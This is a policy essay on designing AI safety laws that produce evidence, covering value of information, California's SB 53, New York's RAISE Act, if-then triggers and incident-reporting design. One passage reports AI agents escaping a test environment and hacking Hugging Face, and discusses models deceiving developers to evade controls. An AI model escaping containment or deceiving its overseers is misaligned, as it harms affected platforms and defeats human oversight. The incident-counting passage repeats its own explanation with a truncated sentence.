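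The group's forecasts also change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all now expected a fully automated AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Before that, even the member with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. They changed their minds because of new evidence, as forecasters should, but a law based on the earlier forecast would have been out of date within months. Sarma and colleagues note that influential models of AI progress usually come from single teams, and that independent researchers haven't systematically reproduced them or tested their assumptions.

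Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that gaining "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of three days or six weeks falls far short of that, so a government can safely conclude that one such pause won't gain the time he wanted. But it would be unsafe to conclude that the pause is worthless, because that would mean trusting the low estimate and ignoring what the company did with the six weeks, which Lifland's figure doesn't measure.

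## Rules that produce evidence

A government that doesn't know whether licensing is worth choosing may be able to find out. Whether it should try depends on how much the answer would improve its decision and whether the evidence will emerge anyway or only after some rule is in force.

### What learning is worth

The *value of information* is how much a decision-maker can expect a decision to improve if they learn something first. If the three states in the invented loss table for waiting, reporting duties and licensing are equally likely, reporting has the lowest expected loss, at 56.7. A government that knew the true state would wait if the risk was mild (a loss of 0), require licences if the risk was serious and the rules worked (35), and wait if the rules failed (100). Its average loss would be 45, so perfect knowledge is worth 11.7, which is the most any study could be worth to this government.

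Most studies answer only part of the question. Suppose a research programme would show whether the risk is serious, but not how well the rules work. If the risk turned out to be serious, reporting and licensing would both have an expected loss of 82.5. The overall expected loss would fall only to 55, so the programme is worth 1.7.

Suppose another programme would show whether the rules work, but not whether the risk is serious. The government would require licences if the rules worked (an expected loss of 33.3) and wait if they didn't (66.7). The average loss is 50, so the programme is worth 6.7, four times as much as the first. Different numbers could reverse the ranking, but a government that pays only for research on how dangerous AI is may be funding the less useful research.

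### Keeping options open

*Option value* is the benefit of being able to change course after learning more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can justify holding back from an irreversible step, such as building on wilderness land.

Suppose the losses in the table are spread evenly over ten years, and the government adopts reporting duties, learns the true state after one year and then switches to the best policy. Its expected loss is 46.2 (a tenth of 56.7 plus nine tenths of 45). If it could never change the law, its expected loss would be 56.7, so being able to change the law reduces the expected loss by 10.5. If the evidence took five years to arrive, the reduction would be only 5.8.

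Opponents of regulation can use option value to argue for delay, since laws are hard to repeal. The same reasoning counts against publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

A government can learn by waiting if the evidence will arrive anyway. Laboratory trials of new models will continue whatever a legislature does, and one state can observe the effects of another's law, unless every state is waiting. But waiting won't reveal faults that companies are free to keep secret. In the example, a government that waits a year, learns nothing and then adopts reporting duties has an expected loss of 57.7, slightly higher than if it had adopted them at once.

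### Fifteen evidence-seeking objectives

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process regulation that would produce evidence about AI. The table groups them by the kind of evidence they would provide.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Expertise in government | An institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Basic facts | Registration of advanced models; a description of each model and its intended uses; records of computing power |
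| Risks and safeguards | The developer's own risk assessment; an independent assessment; a plan to reduce risks to society; monitoring reports after release; a summary of security measures; a description of shutdown procedures |
| Scrutiny of the documents | Redacted versions for the public and full versions for the authorities; power for courts to compare a company's documents with its competitors' |
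| Evidence from events and insiders | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reporting |

In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions against this list. The EU met nine objectives fully and five partly. Canada and the UK met only one, by having an institute. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare documents as proposed.

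Some of that comparison is now out of date, especially for the United States, where three states have since acted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the clearest example. It took effect in January 2026 and covers about half the list. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release an advanced model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of learning about. SB 53 doesn't require an independent assessment, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

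New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also reports that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

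The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, but it has since delayed other parts of its AI Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, would now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay also postpones any evidence from those duties.

### What counts as an incident

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims. How much the state learns this way depends heavily on what companies have to report.

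In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An incident like this could fall outside the law because of how the law defines a reportable incident. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

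A high reporting threshold spares officials from trivial reports, but it also excludes most near misses, the events airlines learn from. If a law covers only disasters, its register could stay empty for years.

Employees are another source of evidence, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this protection. An engineer on another team who happens to find a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

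On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California's state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, which aren't law yet, include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

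### If-then triggers

The researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024 proposed their own measures for producing it in 2025. Several of these, including testing before release, disclosure and monitoring after release, overlap with the 15 objectives. The researchers also wanted developers and evaluators to explain the conditions of each test, such as who paid for it, how much access the evaluators had and whether they were free to publish bad results. Readers need these details to judge what a good result means.

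Another proposal is a legal safe harbour to protect outside researchers who follow set rules and report flaws responsibly. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service. They can lose their accounts or face legal action.

Their most distinctive idea is the *if-then trigger*, which links a specified piece of evidence to a response agreed in advance. For example, a legislature could decide now that if a controlled trial shows that a model makes novices much better at producing a pathogen, developers must get approval before releasing models like it. Someone who expects this result next year and someone who thinks it will never come can both vote for the trigger, because they disagree only about whether it will apply.

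Triggers reduce the temptation to keep demanding more evidence as it comes in. But whoever measures the result has a lot of power. METR, for example, wasn't convinced that Anthropic's models of July 2026 were still below the company's early-warning threshold. A trigger in law should therefore name an independent body to run the test, and state what happens if a developer refuses access or the result is ambiguous.

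### Making a law testable

A legislature can make it much easier to learn whether a law works by deciding a few things before the law takes effect.

A law should specify which outcomes will be measured and require a first measurement before it takes effect, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards. It can introduce its requirements in stages, or select some inspections at random, to create a comparison group. Researchers need access to the data, under confidentiality rules if necessary. The law should also set a date by which legislators must review the results. A *sunset clause* goes further by ending the law unless they renew it.

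SB 53 does little to produce evidence on whether it works. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, and the Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover. The law doesn't require anyone to measure whether it reduces harm, and it has no expiry date. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the law doesn't list outside researchers among those who may receive them.

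Comparing states has limited value because the same few companies sell the same models in all of them, but it could expose missing reports. California's and New York's definitions of a critical incident overlap heavily, so if a company reports an incident to only one state, it may have been required to report it to both. Officials could check this only by sharing confidential reports. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that they use an existing platform for financial regulators.

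### Two experiments with inspections

Regulators have tested their own methods before. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent.

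In another Gujarat experiment, the team behind the auditor trial worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly better. The regulator's inspectors were good at guessing which factories polluted most, and the team estimated that the visits inspectors chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

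Officials who choose inspections by lottery can't go where they suspect the worst problems. A sensible compromise is to let them pursue serious cases freely and choose only some of the remaining inspections at random.

Both experiments also had hundreds of sites, but there are only a few leading AI developers. A regulator could get around this by randomly selecting among reported faults instead of companies.

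### A design for incident reporting

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious faults and near misses. A rise in reports could mean that there are more incidents or that developers are disclosing them more honestly, so the state also pays researchers to look for incidents independently in court filings, news stories and users' complaints. The researchers start a year before the reporting requirement takes effect.

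In one year, companies report 40 incidents and the researchers find 30, of which 12 are on both lists. Companies therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents the researchers found, or 40 percent. If that rate holds for all incidents, there were about

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The overlap between two lists of incidents can be used to estimate the total number, including those on neither list. Suppose companies report 40 incidents and researchers separately find 30, of which 12 are also on the companies' list. The companies reported 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is 100. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Two years later, companies report 60 incidents and the researchers again find 30, but 24 are now on both lists, so the estimated total is 75. Reports have risen by half while estimated incidents have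 fallen by a quarter, which a simple count of reports would have hidden. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Spectacular incidents tend to be on both, so the true total is probably higher.

The state then tests whether following up on reports leads to more repairs. Officials always check the most dangerous faults. For the rest, a lottery decides which half will be inspected after 60 days, and officials tell the companies in advance which faults those are. If companies had to guess, they might repair everything, and the comparison would not show the benefit of inspections. At the end of the year, independent engineers check all the faults.

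Suppose companies have repaired 40 of the 50 faults on the inspection list and 30 of the other 50. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so inspections probably helped. With only 20 faults in total, the margin would be about 39 points, and the same difference would be almost no evidence that inspections helped. A small state would need to combine its results with other states' or run the test for several years.

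The law should state what would count as failure. These thresholds are only examples:

| What should happen | What the state measures | Failure after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report incidents | Share of the researchers' incidents that companies also reported | Below half |
| Officials warn other developers | Time from report to warning | Over 30 days in most cases |
| Inspections lead to repairs | Repair rates with and without inspection | Enough faults for a clear answer, and no useful difference |
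| Harm falls | Estimated incidents, adjusted for how much people use AI | No fall, although the earlier steps worked |

The last row is the weakest test because it has no comparison group. The other rows are easier to interpret and show where the law needs fixing. If companies report honestly but officials take six months to warn anyone, the state should hire more officials before it abandons reporting.

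### Burden, formality and unused data

Reporting takes engineers' time, and the value of the information it provides limits how much time it should take. A form that no official would ever act on isn't worth filling in. In the loss table, reporting adds 5 to the loss, and perfect knowledge would reduce the expected loss by 11.7. Even if reporting prevented no harm directly, it would be worthwhile if it provided at least 43 percent of the value of perfect knowledge.

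A duty to report can also go largely unmet. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined how well US federal agencies had carried out two executive orders and an act of Congress on AI. In late 2022, the researchers could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to submit AI plans had not done so, and roughly half or more had not published a list of their AI systems.

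The search covered only public documents, so agencies may have met some requirements privately. But when an agency had to publish something, a missing document is strong evidence that it didn't comply. Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of staff, expertise and leadership, along with vague instructions. They recommend that such rules specify who must comply, which systems count as AI and how to interpret silence.

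An incident-reporting law could require any company that reports no incidents in a quarter to file a *nil return*, a signed statement that it knows of none. A false nil return would be a clear violation, whereas a missing audit under New York City's hiring-software law doesn't by itself show that an employer broke the law.

Officials may also collect data and never use it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina has duties in force that let officials see which AI systems state agencies use, but its procedures for people to challenge or correct an AI-assisted decision are still only advisory. The researchers warn that such inventories might build public trust before people have real protection, though they present this as a risk to test and haven't shown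 that it happens.

SB 53 has a similar gap. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but it doesn't have to warn other developers. Staffing is also a worry, since New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general has since announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

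### Rules and systems that change too soon

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Rules can also become hard to change once agencies and auditing firms depend on them. A sunset clause helps, though it gives companies a regular opportunity to get rid of a rule that works.

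Politicians have changed or dropped several recent AI rules before anybody could measure their effects. Stanford HAI was tracking how agencies carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. Governor Newsom may well have been right to order new rules for California, but he did so less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, before the first yearly summary of incidents was due.

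Legislators can reduce this problem by keeping measurements stable when they change legal duties. If California widens its definition of an incident, officials should also keep a separate count under the old definition so that people can compare one year with the next.

AI systems may also change before the results of a test arrive. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to prefer reporting duties to detailed technical standards, but reporting duties can go out of date too. Those in SB 53, for example, rely on a training threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations.

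Findings about how companies behave should last longer than findings about particular models, because managers change more slowly than models do. If a study in 2027 shows that one filter blocks one kind of attack, the result may be useless for the next model. A finding that companies repair more faults when they know an inspector is coming should stay useful for longer.
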